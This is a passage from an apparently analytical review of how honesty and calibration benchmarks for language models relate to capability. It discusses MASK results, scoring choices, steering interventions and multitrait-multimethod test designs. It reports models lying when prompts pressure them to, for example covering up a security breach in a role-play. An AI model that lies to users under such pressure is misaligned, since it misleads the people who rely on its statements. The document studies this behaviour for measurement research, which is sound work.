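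Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, got a better honesty score than Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it lied in only 13 per cent of the examples. But it was openly honest in just 14 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for Claude. Llama was evasive or had no consistent belief in the other 73 per cent.

The published results for all 32 models show how much depends on the choice of score:

| Honesty score | Correlation with accuracy | 95% interval |
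|---|---|---|
| Share of examples without a lie | −0.70 | −0.85 to −0.47 |
| Honest share of honest answers and lies | −0.54 | −0.75 to −0.23 |
| Share of examples with an openly honest answer | 0.21 | −0.15 to 0.52 |

A missing belief also counts as inaccurate, which lowers the top figure and raises the bottom one. The bottom figure also depends heavily on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and falls to 0.08 without it. The middle score is the fairest of the three, though imperfect. A reader proposed it in reply to the forum post announcing MASK. Ren and colleagues answered that it drops different examples for different models, which may make the comparison unfair, but that they considered both scores equally valid.

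Their own variant keeps evasive replies but leaves out examples in which the model has no belief. With this variant, the correlation between honesty and compute is weaker but still negative. It disappears under a stricter rule that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts at the same prompt. They say they are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it declines.

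Results also differ between model series. Among the seven Qwen 2.5 models, honest answers fell from 51 per cent of all honest answers and lies in the smallest model to 32 per cent in the largest, with only one small reversal. The three Llama 3.1 models show no such trend, at 44, 38 and 44 per cent from smallest to largest. Larger Qwen models probably did lie more, but the trend doesn't hold for every series.

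### Lying or playing a part

A model may also contradict its beliefs because it treats the prompt as a request for fiction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a MASK prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. The president asks whether there has been a breach, and the prompt gives the agent a reason to cover one up. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing the agent's ramrod posture and steady voice before assuring the president that everything was secure, and MASK counts this reply as a lie.

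The three Google DeepMind researchers also asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to appear in real use. The larger and newer models rated most MASK prompts as implausible, and all the models except Gemma rated most categories as much less plausible than a set of real prompts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to guess the job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, it often answered that they were an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted this answer.

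If capable models recognize fiction more easily and play along, their honesty scores will fall even if they are no more willing to deceive a real person. Their scores could also fall if they are better at following instructions to lie. According to Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, 15 to 25 per cent of the prompts in most categories, and about half of those on disinformation, directly ask the model to take a position that contradicts its beliefs.

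Ren and colleagues tried to exclude obviously fictional scenarios. They also asked GPT-4o, after each reply, to step out of its role and say whether it had lied. Its answers matched MASK's labels in 84 per cent of the clear cases. But a model that was only playing a role would also confirm afterwards that its statement was untrue, so the check suggests that GPT-4o knew its statement was false, not that it meant to deceive anyone.

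A comparison with models' stated preferences gives better support for MASK. The same researchers had models choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet with all the cash and falsifying a financial report, then used the choices to estimate how much each model valued honesty. Models that valued it more tended to lie less on MASK, and the correlation was −0.52 even when the analysis included examples where the model had no belief. This is evidence of convergent validity because the two tests have very different formats. However, the comparison leaves out models with inconsistent preferences and doesn't control for capability, which might affect both measures.

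### Whether the negative relation has lasted

Among newer models, the correlation has often been positive. The forum post *Smarter Models Lie Less* compares scores from the public MASK leaderboard with scores on the capability benchmarks ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles), LiveBench (a range of regularly updated tasks), and Humanity's Last Exam.

| Capability benchmark | Number of models | Correlation with MASK | 95% interval |
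|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 26 | 0.52 | 0.23 to 0.70 |
| LiveBench | 24 | 0.47 | 0.15 to 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28 | 0.15 | −0.21 to 0.50 |

The leaderboard uses the same honesty score as the original study, so the scoring formula can't explain the reversal. The choice of models may explain part of it. Scale Labs reports that evasive replies and missing beliefs make up about 25 to 35 per cent of responses for the leaderboard's models, far below the 73 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B. Without tiny models, the advantage of having no beliefs largely disappears. Some developers may also have begun training their models to resist this kind of pressure.

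*DeepSight* (2026) likewise finds that larger open models are more honest. Models with more than 30 billion parameters averaged higher than smaller ones on the honesty tests MASK (0.47 against 0.40), DeceptionBench (0.80 against 0.67) and BeHonest (0.66 against 0.56). The smaller group included models of 24 to 30 billion parameters, so the larger models weren't being compared mainly with models that know very little.

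*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* (2026) added seven newer models to the original comparison of honesty with compute and found more mixed results. Most scored near or below the original downward trend in honesty, but two scored far above it and were also at or near the top for accuracy. The preview gives no figures, and developers of closed models don't publish their training compute, so the models' positions relative to the trend are approximate.

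Neither a negative nor a positive correlation seems to hold for models in general. The October 2026 leaderboard has examples that break either rule:

| Model | MASK honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 88 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50 |

Claude 3 Opus came out in early 2024 and is much less capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it lied less than half as often. Size doesn't reliably predict honesty either. In a rerun of MASK for *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of deception in a game, the huge Kimi-K2.5 scored 58 and the much smaller Gemma4-26B-A4B scored 55. These differences fit Ren and colleagues' explanation of their own results, which is that high honesty scores come more from design decisions and fine-tuning than from capability.

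*Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that letting a model reason before it answers can make it more honest. On the leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72 without extended reasoning and 82 with it. But o3-mini scores 50 at low effort and 47 at high effort, a difference within the margin of error, so more reasoning doesn't always make a model more honest.

The highest score on the leaderboard is now 96, which leaves little room to tell the best models apart. The scores also overstate how often these models are openly honest. If evasive replies and missing beliefs still make up 25 to 35 per cent of the total, a model that scores 96 gives an openly honest answer in only 61 to 71 per cent of cases.

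### Making a model lie less

Ren and colleagues tried two ways to make small Llama 2 models more honest. One added a sentence to the instructions asking the model to be honest and truthful. The other, a form of representation engineering, changed the model's internal activity. The researchers recorded how that activity differed between prompts that encouraged honesty and those that encouraged dishonesty, then trained small add-on components to push the model in the honest direction.

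| Intervention | Improvement for Llama 2 7B | Improvement for Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| Representation engineering | 6.6% | 13.1% |

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a larger effect on the more capable Llama 3.3 70B. Its three methods, which adjust the model's internal activity while it writes, raised the MASK score from 54 per cent to between 76 and 81 per cent. The gains were largest for known facts and facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller for invented statistics.

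Some of these gains may come from evasion. The original study measured improvement by the share of examples without a lie, which also rises when a model avoids the question. The steering study describes its score as the fraction of honest answers, but it may count evasive answers too. Its baseline of 54 per cent is close to the 55 per cent of examples in which Llama 3.3 70B didn't lie in the original results, and far from the 25 per cent in which it was openly honest. Still, a one-sentence instruction can't have given a model new knowledge, so at least some of what MASK measures can change while the model's knowledge stays the same.

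### Factor studies of safety benchmarks

A factor analysis can show whether honesty or truthfulness tests share something that capability tests don't, provided it includes both. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the largest sample so far, with 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory estimates a model's ability on a benchmark from its answers to individual questions. If θ is the ability, *b* the difficulty of a question and *a* how sharply the question separates strong from weak models, then

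$$P(\text{desired answer}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the difficulty gives the desired answer half the time. With *a* = 2, a model one unit above the difficulty gives it 88 per cent of the time. "Ability" here means only a tendency to give the answer the benchmark rewards, which may be a refusal.

The researchers estimated the models' ability separately on each benchmark, then looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete data. A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variance and fitted badly, while three factors explained 77 per cent and fitted well. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01).

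This result can't show that truthfulness is separate from capability, because none of the eight benchmarks was a general capability test. If the truthfulness factor is mostly knowledge, and knowledge is unrelated to how readily a model refuses harmful requests, the two factors would be just as independent as the study found. This is a realistic possibility, since *Safetywashing* reports a correlation of 0.81 between TruthfulQA and capability.

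The factor is also weakly defined. It depends on two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and the second tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't clearly tell from their data whether there are two factors or three, and that the factor names summarize patterns in the results and aren't necessarily validated constructs.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organization, includes the missing capability tests. It covers 100 open models, six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. Its method estimates several abilities at once, so that success on a single question can depend on more than one of them. With two abilities, the usual formula replaces $a(\theta-b)$ with

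$$a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are how much the question depends on each ability and *d* reflects its difficulty. Without knowing which benchmarks were supposed to measure what, the analysis found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, and found them again each time the researchers repeated it.

The table below shows some of the correlations. The direction of such a dimension is arbitrary, and higher values on the published safety dimension appear to mean less safety, so the table reverses its sign.

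| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

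Refusing harmful requests is largely separate from reasoning in these models, but a benchmark labelled as a safety test may still largely measure reasoning. BBQ, for example, is presented as a measure of bias but ranks models much as a reasoning test does, which makes it in practice a case of the jangle fallacy, where one trait is treated as two because it has two names. *Safetywashing* had earlier found the same for the BBQ questions whose text gives enough information to answer them.

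The Ai2 study measured capability but included no tests of truthfulness, honesty or calibration, and its models all date from March 2025 or earlier. The other study tested truthfulness without measuring capability. Adding TruthfulQA and MASK to the Ai2 study would be a fairly direct test of whether either benchmark measures anything beyond reasoning and refusal.

### Other tests of epistemic virtue

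Newer tests of honesty seldom report a correlation with a demanding measure of capability. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a study of models for use by the Dutch government, honesty rose slightly with factual accuracy. But GPT-5 was the most accurate model and had the lowest honesty score, while GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral Small 24B did well on both. The study concludes that honesty and factual accuracy depend on different properties of a model. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the study covered a limited number of models and found only a slight trend, with one striking exception.

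Şenol and colleagues tested 14 models for epistemic honesty, with scores ranging from 0.31 to 0.81. To check whether the low scorers couldn't read the material, they gave the models short documents in two versions, one with the requested value and one without it. In 96 per cent of 3,624 pairs, the model reported the value when it was there and gave no value when it wasn't. The small differences between models on this test were consistent with chance, so poor reading can't explain the wide spread in honesty scores.

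That check was deliberately easy, though, and the models' scores on it were nearly identical, so Şenol and colleagues did not calculate a correlation. They note that a harder reasoning test might well show one.

*CLINIC* (2025) measures honesty in healthcare by whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the necessary knowledge. Models specialized in medicine consistently scored poorly, often answering despite uncertainty. Phi-4mini, a small general model, did well in widely used languages but much worse in languages with little training data. The study gives no correlation with capability, but Phi-4mini's results show that a model's tendency to decline appropriately can depend on the language.

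The ability to deceive may depend on capability even when the inclination to deceive doesn't. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) put eight models in a game from economics, in which an adviser knows a number and wants the listener to act as if it were somewhat higher. The difference is the adviser's bias. In theory, the adviser should reveal only a range. By default, the models instead reported the true number plus their bias, so a listener who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number.

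When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theoretical solution had, the models that reason before answering could work out the exact ranges, and the strongest did so in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages. The models without such reasoning never did. But using the ranges usually left the adviser worse off, because the listener had already learned to correct for the bias. The game therefore doesn't show whether the listener could still infer the truth so easily from the stronger models' messages if being vague benefited the adviser.

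## Multitrait-multimethod tests on language models

Most of the comparisons so far set one calibration or honesty score against one capability score. If the two scores correlate, the traits may be related or the tests may share a method, and a single pair of scores isn't enough to tell which. Campbell and Fiske's matrix can separate these explanations because it measures every trait by more than one method. Few of the psychological tests they examined met their standards. One example used ratings of schoolchildren that Truman Kelley, the critic of the jangle fallacy, published with a colleague in 1934. Classmates' ratings of a pupil's honesty correlated 0.74 with their ratings of the pupil's courtesy, but only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. Classmates' general impression of the pupil, good or bad, probably influenced both ratings.

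### A worked matrix

Suppose a researcher measures calibration and capability in the same models, once with multiple-choice questions and once with open ones. Higher calibration scores mean better calibration. These correlations are invented:

| | Calibration, multiple choice | Capability, multiple choice | Calibration, open | Capability, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, multiple choice | – | | | |
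| Capability, multiple choice | 0.60 | – | | |
| Calibration, open | 0.50 | 0.40 | – | |
| Capability, open | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.55 | – |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

| Requirement | Calibration | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two methods of measuring the trait agree substantially | 0.50: passes | 0.85: passes |
| They agree more than scores that share neither trait nor method | 0.50 against 0.40: passes | 0.85 against 0.40: passes |
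| They agree more than scores for different traits that share a method | 0.50 against 0.60 and 0.55: fails | 0.85 against 0.60 and 0.55: passes |
| The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method | Needs a third trait | Needs a third trait |

Calibration fails the third requirement because a model's calibration on multiple-choice questions is easier to predict from its accuracy in that format than from its calibration on open questions. Campbell and Fiske thought this failure was typical of research on individual differences, so it doesn't rule out a separate trait. It does show that the method strongly influences the scores. Correlations between the two traits are 0.15 to 0.20 higher within a method than across methods, which indicates method variance if the scores are about equally reliable.

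The matrix also provides an estimate of how closely the traits themselves are related. Let $c_M$ and $c_O$ be the loadings of the two calibration scores on the calibration trait, $a_M$ and $a_O$ those of the capability scores on the capability trait, and φ the correlation between the traits. If the two formats have no method variance in common, then

$$c_M c_O = 0.50 \qquad a_M a_O = 0.85 \qquad c_M a_O\,\varphi = a_M c_O\,\varphi = 0.40$$

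Multiplying the two cross-trait correlations together and dividing by the other two leaves φ², so

$$\varphi = \frac{0.40}{\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.85}} \approx 0.61$$

The traits would share about 38 per cent of their variance, somewhat more than rationality and intelligence did in the Atlanta study, where the latent correlation was 0.54. Calibration can therefore fail one of the requirements and still be far from identical to capability. But the estimate is imprecise. With 50 independent models, the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.40 runs from 0.14 to 0.61, and applying the formula to those limits gives a correlation between the traits of 0.21 to 0.94.

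Part of the extra correlation within a method may come from lucky guesses, which affect both scores when the scores are based on the same answers. A researcher can avoid this by calculating accuracy on the odd-numbered questions and calibration on the even-numbered ones, for example. If the 0.60 in the table then fell to 0.50, shared luck would have accounted for half of the gap between 0.60 and 0.40. Splitting the questions does not remove the systematic influence of accuracy on calibration scores.

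### Trait and method factors

Psychologists now usually analyse such a matrix with confirmatory factor analysis. In the standard model, the score for trait *t* measured by method *m* has a part due to the trait, a part due to the method and an error:

$$x_{tm} = \lambda_{tm}T_t + \kappa_{tm}M_m + e_{tm}$$

A large $\lambda$ means the score mostly reflects the trait, and a large $\kappa$ means it mostly reflects the method. The correlation between the calibration and capability factors is then an estimate of φ that accounts for noise and method variance.

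The invented matrix is too small to estimate this model. It has six correlations, but the model has ten unknowns: four trait loadings, four method loadings, one correlation between the traits and one between the methods. Three traits measured by three methods would give 36 correlations for 24 unknowns, so it would be possible to find that the model doesn't fit the data.

Even then, fitting the model often produces no solution or an impossible one, such as one with negative error variances, according to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026). This can happen with simulated data that researchers built to fit the model. Some researchers avoid the problem by assuming that the methods are uncorrelated or by dropping one of the method factors. Others drop all the method factors and let the errors of scores that share a method correlate. Experts don't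 agree on which version is best.

Marsh and colleagues propose a simpler approach, which they demonstrated on 18,047 school students. The researcher splits each test into several parts, uses them to estimate a latent factor for every combination of trait and method, and applies the old requirements to the correlations between these factors, with a significance test for each. AI researchers can easily split a test into parts, because a model will answer thousands of questions, but they have far fewer than 18,000 models to test.

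They also give a reason not to treat the effects of the method as noise. A model's general habit of giving high percentages makes it harder to measure what the model recognizes about its own answers, but for a user who sees only the percentages, that habit is the main problem.

### Scoring format and benchmark correlations

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) come closest to a full multitrait-multimethod matrix for language models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight of the benchmarks because they ranked models poorly, and sorted the benchmarks into 11 concepts. The concepts include reasoning, knowledge, refusal and bias, but not calibration or honesty.

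For three of the concepts (reasoning, comprehension and refusal), Desai and colleagues could compare the influence of concept and scoring format. They predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free text that a program compares with a fixed answer, and free text that another language model judges. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they distinguished only between tests with a language-model judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more similarly to other multiple-choice tests than to the other refusal tests.

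These benchmarks were not designed to test every concept in every format, so the regression can't fully separate the effect of concept from the effect of format. Still, two honesty tests that both use a language-model judge could agree largely because of the judge.

### Ways of eliciting confidence

For calibration, the method includes the source of the confidence figure. If token probabilities, stated percentages and decisions to decline to answer all reflect one trait, they should rank models similarly on calibration.

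Token probabilities alone can vary a great deal with the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* took fixed answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text before the answer. The average probability of the answer was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced it. The change also altered the ranking of the answers, raising the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.76, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change clearly reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the better AUROC.

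Agreement between measures of confidence can also depend on the language. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), which tested seven models, calibration error in English was about the same for token probabilities and stated confidence. On African-language versions of a multiple-choice exam, the error was 0.43 for token probabilities and 0.56 for stated confidence.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tests whether confidence predicts when a model declines to answer. Four models answered questions and gave their confidence before they had the option to decline. Stated confidence and adjusted token probabilities both predicted which questions a model would later decline, and the two together predicted this better than either alone. Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it must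 contain something besides a noisy estimate of correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that reported confidence tracks whether a model goes on to answer instead of declining more closely than it tracks whether the answer is correct. It also finds that its three confidence measures, two stated and one based on token probabilities, are only partly correlated.

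These correlations are mostly across questions within a model, whereas a multitrait-multimethod matrix needs correlations across models. Suppose stated confidence rises in step with token probability in every model, but each developer has trained its models to a different overall level of stated confidence. The two measures will then rank questions by difficulty in the same order within each model, but may rank the models by overconfidence in completely different orders. Four, five or seven models are too few to test whether the measures give similar rankings of models.

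### Yes-or-no confidence in 20 models

Moran and Whiting (2026) tested a larger sample of 20 models in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked each model, yes or no, whether it could answer questions from six benchmarks on general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. In some versions, they asked before the model had attempted the problem. In others, the model had already solved the problem with extra information, and they asked whether it could have done so without that information.

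Ordinary correlations are misleading for yes-or-no data. Suppose model P says yes to 50 of 100 questions and model Q to 90, including all of P's 50. They could be judging difficulty in exactly the same way, with Q merely less cautious, but their answers correlate only 0.33. A tetrachoric correlation corrects for this by assuming that each model has an underlying, normally distributed confidence and says yes when it exceeds a threshold. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of questions to which two models say yes, the tetrachoric correlation is the value of ρ that satisfies

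$$P(\text{both yes}) = \Phi_2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A),\,\Phi^{-1}(p_B);\,\rho\big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a threshold on the normal curve, and $\Phi_2$ is the cumulative distribution of two normal variables with correlation ρ. For models P and Q, the result is 1.

Moran and Whiting calculated this for every pair of models and looked for common factors. They removed the passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that one factor explained about 55 per cent of the variance in confidence. In earlier sections, models were the test-takers and benchmarks were the tests. Here the questions take the place of the test-takers, so the factor describes how hard a question looks to models in general. Models differ mainly in their thresholds. The results for mathematics and programming are less certain because the data violated the method's assumptions.

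Models that said yes more readily on one task tended to do so on others, with a median correlation of about 0.5. This resembles the confidence factor in people, but the evidence is limited. Although the tests covered six benchmarks, this figure comes from only five sets of answers, three on mathematics problems and two on SQuAD, so some of the correlations compare two versions of a question about the same benchmark. Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident, and such similarities within model families may account for much of the correlation.

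Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, an earlier analysis of 19 models, found almost no relationship between average confidence and accuracy on SQuAD (slope 0.097, *p* = 0.5). The tendency to say yes may therefore be separate from capability, but it isn't calibration. Even if confidence and accuracy are unrelated across models and vary equally, overconfidence will correlate −0.71 with accuracy, because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy.

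### Whether a model knows its own strengths

Moran and Whiting devised pairwise calibration to test whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities or only the general difficulty of a question. For each question, the difference in confidence between models A and B is 1 if only A's confidence response is yes, −1 if only B's is, and 0 if the responses match. They score the difference in performance the same way, based on which model answers correctly. Pairwise calibration is the rank correlation between the two lists of differences (Kendall's τ-b, which allows for ties). It is positive if the more confident model tends to be the one that succeeds.

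The relationship between models' differences in confidence and their differences in accuracy was weak, averaging 0.037 for SQuAD and 0.025 for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Even these small values may not reflect self-knowledge. If one model is both more accurate and more confident than another overall, the two differences will tend to match even if neither model can tell which questions it will get right. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, a set of competition problems.

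The exception came from pairs in which only one model had been trained in step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported the outcome. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because the model is using the ability, not judging it in advance. A user may not care about the difference, since a "yes" after a successful attempt is still useful.

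When asked a yes-or-no question, a model that is 55 per cent confident and one that is 99 per cent confident will both say yes, so the comparison treats them as equal. Moran and Whiting chose this format because many companies don't reveal token probabilities and because models use percentage scales differently. But yes-or-no answers include no confidence level to compare with the success rate, so they can't be used to calculate a calibration error.

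Their own results show signs of lost information. They trained a simple classifier on word counts from each question and the model's reasoning about its confidence, including words such as "maybe" and "wait". On legal questions, it predicted a Gemini Flash model's success with an AUROC of 0.79. The model's own yes-or-no answers, collected 20 times for each question, had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The classifier had learned from examples with known outcomes, which the model hadn't, but the reasoning evidently contained clues that the final yes or no left out.

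In another comparison, the consensus of all the models usually predicted a model's success better than its own repeated answers did. For GPT-4o on MATH, the AUROC was 0.74 for the consensus and 0.63 for its own answers. The consensus has an advantage because averaging over many models cancels out their individual quirks, so this result doesn't rule out that GPT-4o's answers carry information specific to GPT-4o. A fairer test would be whether a model's own answers improve a prediction that already includes the consensus.

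The study is good evidence that current models have little advance knowledge of their own strengths relative to other models. It has less bearing on calibration in the narrow sense, because a developer could match a model's average confidence to its accuracy without giving it that knowledge.

### Two calibration tasks that disagree

In Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, Gemini 2.5 Flash got the best score of eight models on one calibration task, 88 out of 100, and the worst on another, 41. At first sight this suggests that calibration isn't a single trait, but the tasks differ in almost every respect:

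| | Task with a score of 88 | Task with a score of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 24 | 12 |
| Confidence scale | 1 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
| Basis of the score | Correlation between confidence and correctness | Brier score |
| Deductions | None | Up to 30 points if confidence hardly varies |
| What it mainly measures | Confidence discrimination | Calibration and discrimination together |

The score on the 24-question task is $50(1+r)$, where *r* is the correlation between confidence and correctness. A model that gave the same confidence every time would get 50, however overconfident it was. On the 12-question task, Flash gave 100 per cent confidence to eleven answers and 95 per cent to the other, though only eight were right. Without the deductions it would have scored 60. Oliveira set the thresholds for the deductions after seeing the eight models' results. With so few questions, every marking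 error also matters. For example, the automatic scorer rejected a correct list of the 1998 Nobel laureates in physics because it included a middle initial.

Across the eight models, the published scores on the two tasks correlate at −0.52, with a 95% interval from −0.90 to 0.29. Without Flash, the correlation is −0.18. These results show no sign of convergent validity, but eight models are far too few to rule it out. Scoring both sets of questions with both formulas would show how much of Flash's 47-point gap comes from the difference between the formulas.

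The flat confidence on the 12 questions is a practical problem whatever its cause. A company that sent answers to a human reviewer only when confidence fell below 80 per cent would have caught none of Flash's mistakes on those questions.

### What models report about themselves

Questionnaires are easier to run, but they only work if models can describe their own habits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 25 models rate themselves 30 times on each of 240 statements, such as "I state things plainly without qualifying language." The ratings formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models then wrote 2,500 replies to everyday requests. Three language models rated all the replies on the same five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

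| Methods compared | Average correlation for the same trait |
|---|---|
| Self-report and human ratings | 0.09 |
| Self-report and language-model ratings | 0.13 |
| Human and language-model ratings | 0.51 |

The self-reports were very consistent, with reliabilities of at least 0.93, but they fell far short of the requirements. Self-reported responsiveness and boldness correlated at −0.63 with each other, but at only 0.18 and 0.10 with human ratings of the same traits. Noise in the human ratings can't explain most of the weak agreement with them. After correction for unreliability, four of the five correlations with human ratings were still between −0.18 and 0.26, and the fifth, for verbosity, was 0.71.

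The models' order depended on the format of the questionnaire. When they chose between possible responses to a scenario, their order was unrelated to the one they had when they rated statements (average correlation −0.07).

Contreras also published a table labelled a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which compares the five factors with the Big Five personality traits. It can show whether the new factors duplicate the Big Five, and none of its 25 correlations was significant after adjustment for the number of tests. But it isn't quite a multitrait-multimethod matrix in Campbell and Fiske's sense. Both questionnaires are self-reports and they measure different traits, so the table has no correlations between two methods of measuring the same trait.

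The statements covered hedging and confidence under uncertainty, but the study didn't compare confidence with whether answers were correct. Its results are a strong reason not to measure calibration by asking a model how cautious it is.

### A design for the missing matrix

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for language models. It represents a model's answers as points in space and assigns nine existing metrics to three dimensions: instability, position and coverage. For example, if rewording a question moves the answer a long way, the model is unstable.

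Sakhawat and colleagues propose a way to organize measurements. They contribute a review, a set of formulas and a classification. The table they call a matrix lists where each metric belongs but gives no correlations between models. They describe the three dimensions as independent, which only such correlations could establish. Coverage has a single metric, so nobody could check it against a second method. The framework also excludes arithmetic, formal logic and computer code, and none of its metrics compares confidence with accuracy.

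No published study appears to contain a complete matrix for calibration, honesty and capability. One that did could use these nine scores:

| | Multiple choice | Short open answers | Conversation rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share right | Share right | Share of factual claims that are right |
| Calibration | Stated percentage minus accuracy | Confidence implied by declining, minus accuracy | Confidence that readers infer from the wording, minus accuracy |
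| Honesty | Keeping to a belief when the prompt rewards another option | Keeping to a belief when the prompt rewards a false statement | Keeping to a belief when a user pushes for a false statement |

Declining can provide a graded measure of confidence if the penalty for mistakes varies. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs *k* points, a model gains on average by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds

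$$\frac{k}{1+k}$$

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points give thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 per cent. A model that answers under the 9-point penalty but gets only 70 per cent of those answers right is overconfident.

Each of the nine scores should come from its own questions, matched for subject and difficulty, so that luck on one test can't affect another score. Researchers should divide each test into several parts to estimate its reliability. The honesty scores should leave out questions on which a model has no stable belief, or small models will again look honest because they know little. Some of the models should also give all three kinds of confidence on the same questions. Otherwise, disagreement between the calibration scores could come from either the question format or the source of the confidence.

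The number of independent models would still limit the conclusions. If the two correlations are treated as coming from separate samples, a difference between 0.50 and 0.40 would need about 490 models to be statistically significant, while one between 0.50 and 0.20 would need only about 70. With the models that now exist, many of which are closely related, a matrix could probably detect a calibration trait that is largely separate from capability, but not one as closely tied to it as in the invented example.

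## Experiments that change calibration and capability separately

Only an experiment can show whether developers can change a model's calibration without changing its capability. The confidence figures are the easiest thing to change.

### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that image classifiers had become more accurate over the previous decade but much more overconfident. They corrected this with temperature scaling, the method that Ren and colleagues later used to adjust chat models. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each possible answer *k* and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature *T*:

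$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the raw scores for three answers are 4, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 84, 11 and 4 per cent. At a temperature of 2, they are 63, 23 and 14 per cent. The first answer has the highest probability at any temperature, so the model's accuracy can't change.

Guo and colleagues chose the temperature in a fraction of a second, using labelled examples kept out of training. Calibration error fell from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent for one network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, and from 5.5 to 1.9 per cent for one tested on ImageNet. The method didn't help with Reuters news articles, where the error was already below 1 per cent. Mattei and Loureiro later proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the raw scores that always leaves the top answer unchanged.

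Calibration error is therefore separately adjustable, at least when an engineer has access to the raw scores. But temperature looks more like a setting than a trait. The best value depends on the data, and Guo and colleagues assume that new questions will resemble the ones used to choose it. Rescaling also teaches the model nothing about which of its answers are wrong. On questions with two options, it can't change the order of the model's confidence from one question to the next, so the AUROC stays exactly the same. (With more options, the order can shift a little.)

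Guo and colleagues also found that making a network deeper or wider tended to reduce its mistakes but increase its calibration error. Within one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the probabilities got worse. Once a network gets almost all its training images right, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident, and this extra confidence carries over to images it gets wrong.

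### Before and after post-training

Developers turn base models into chat models through post-training. This often includes reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for responses that people or a program judge to be good.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why base models might be well calibrated without anyone intending it. Suppose a base model is 70 per cent confident on a group of questions but gets only 60 per cent of them right. It could predict the text better by making its favoured answers a little less likely, and ordinary training should already have made this easy improvement. This argument works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. It doesn't apply after reinforcement learning, which rewards something other than predicting text, or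 when a model reasons in writing first, because the model may not be able to predict where its reasoning will lead.

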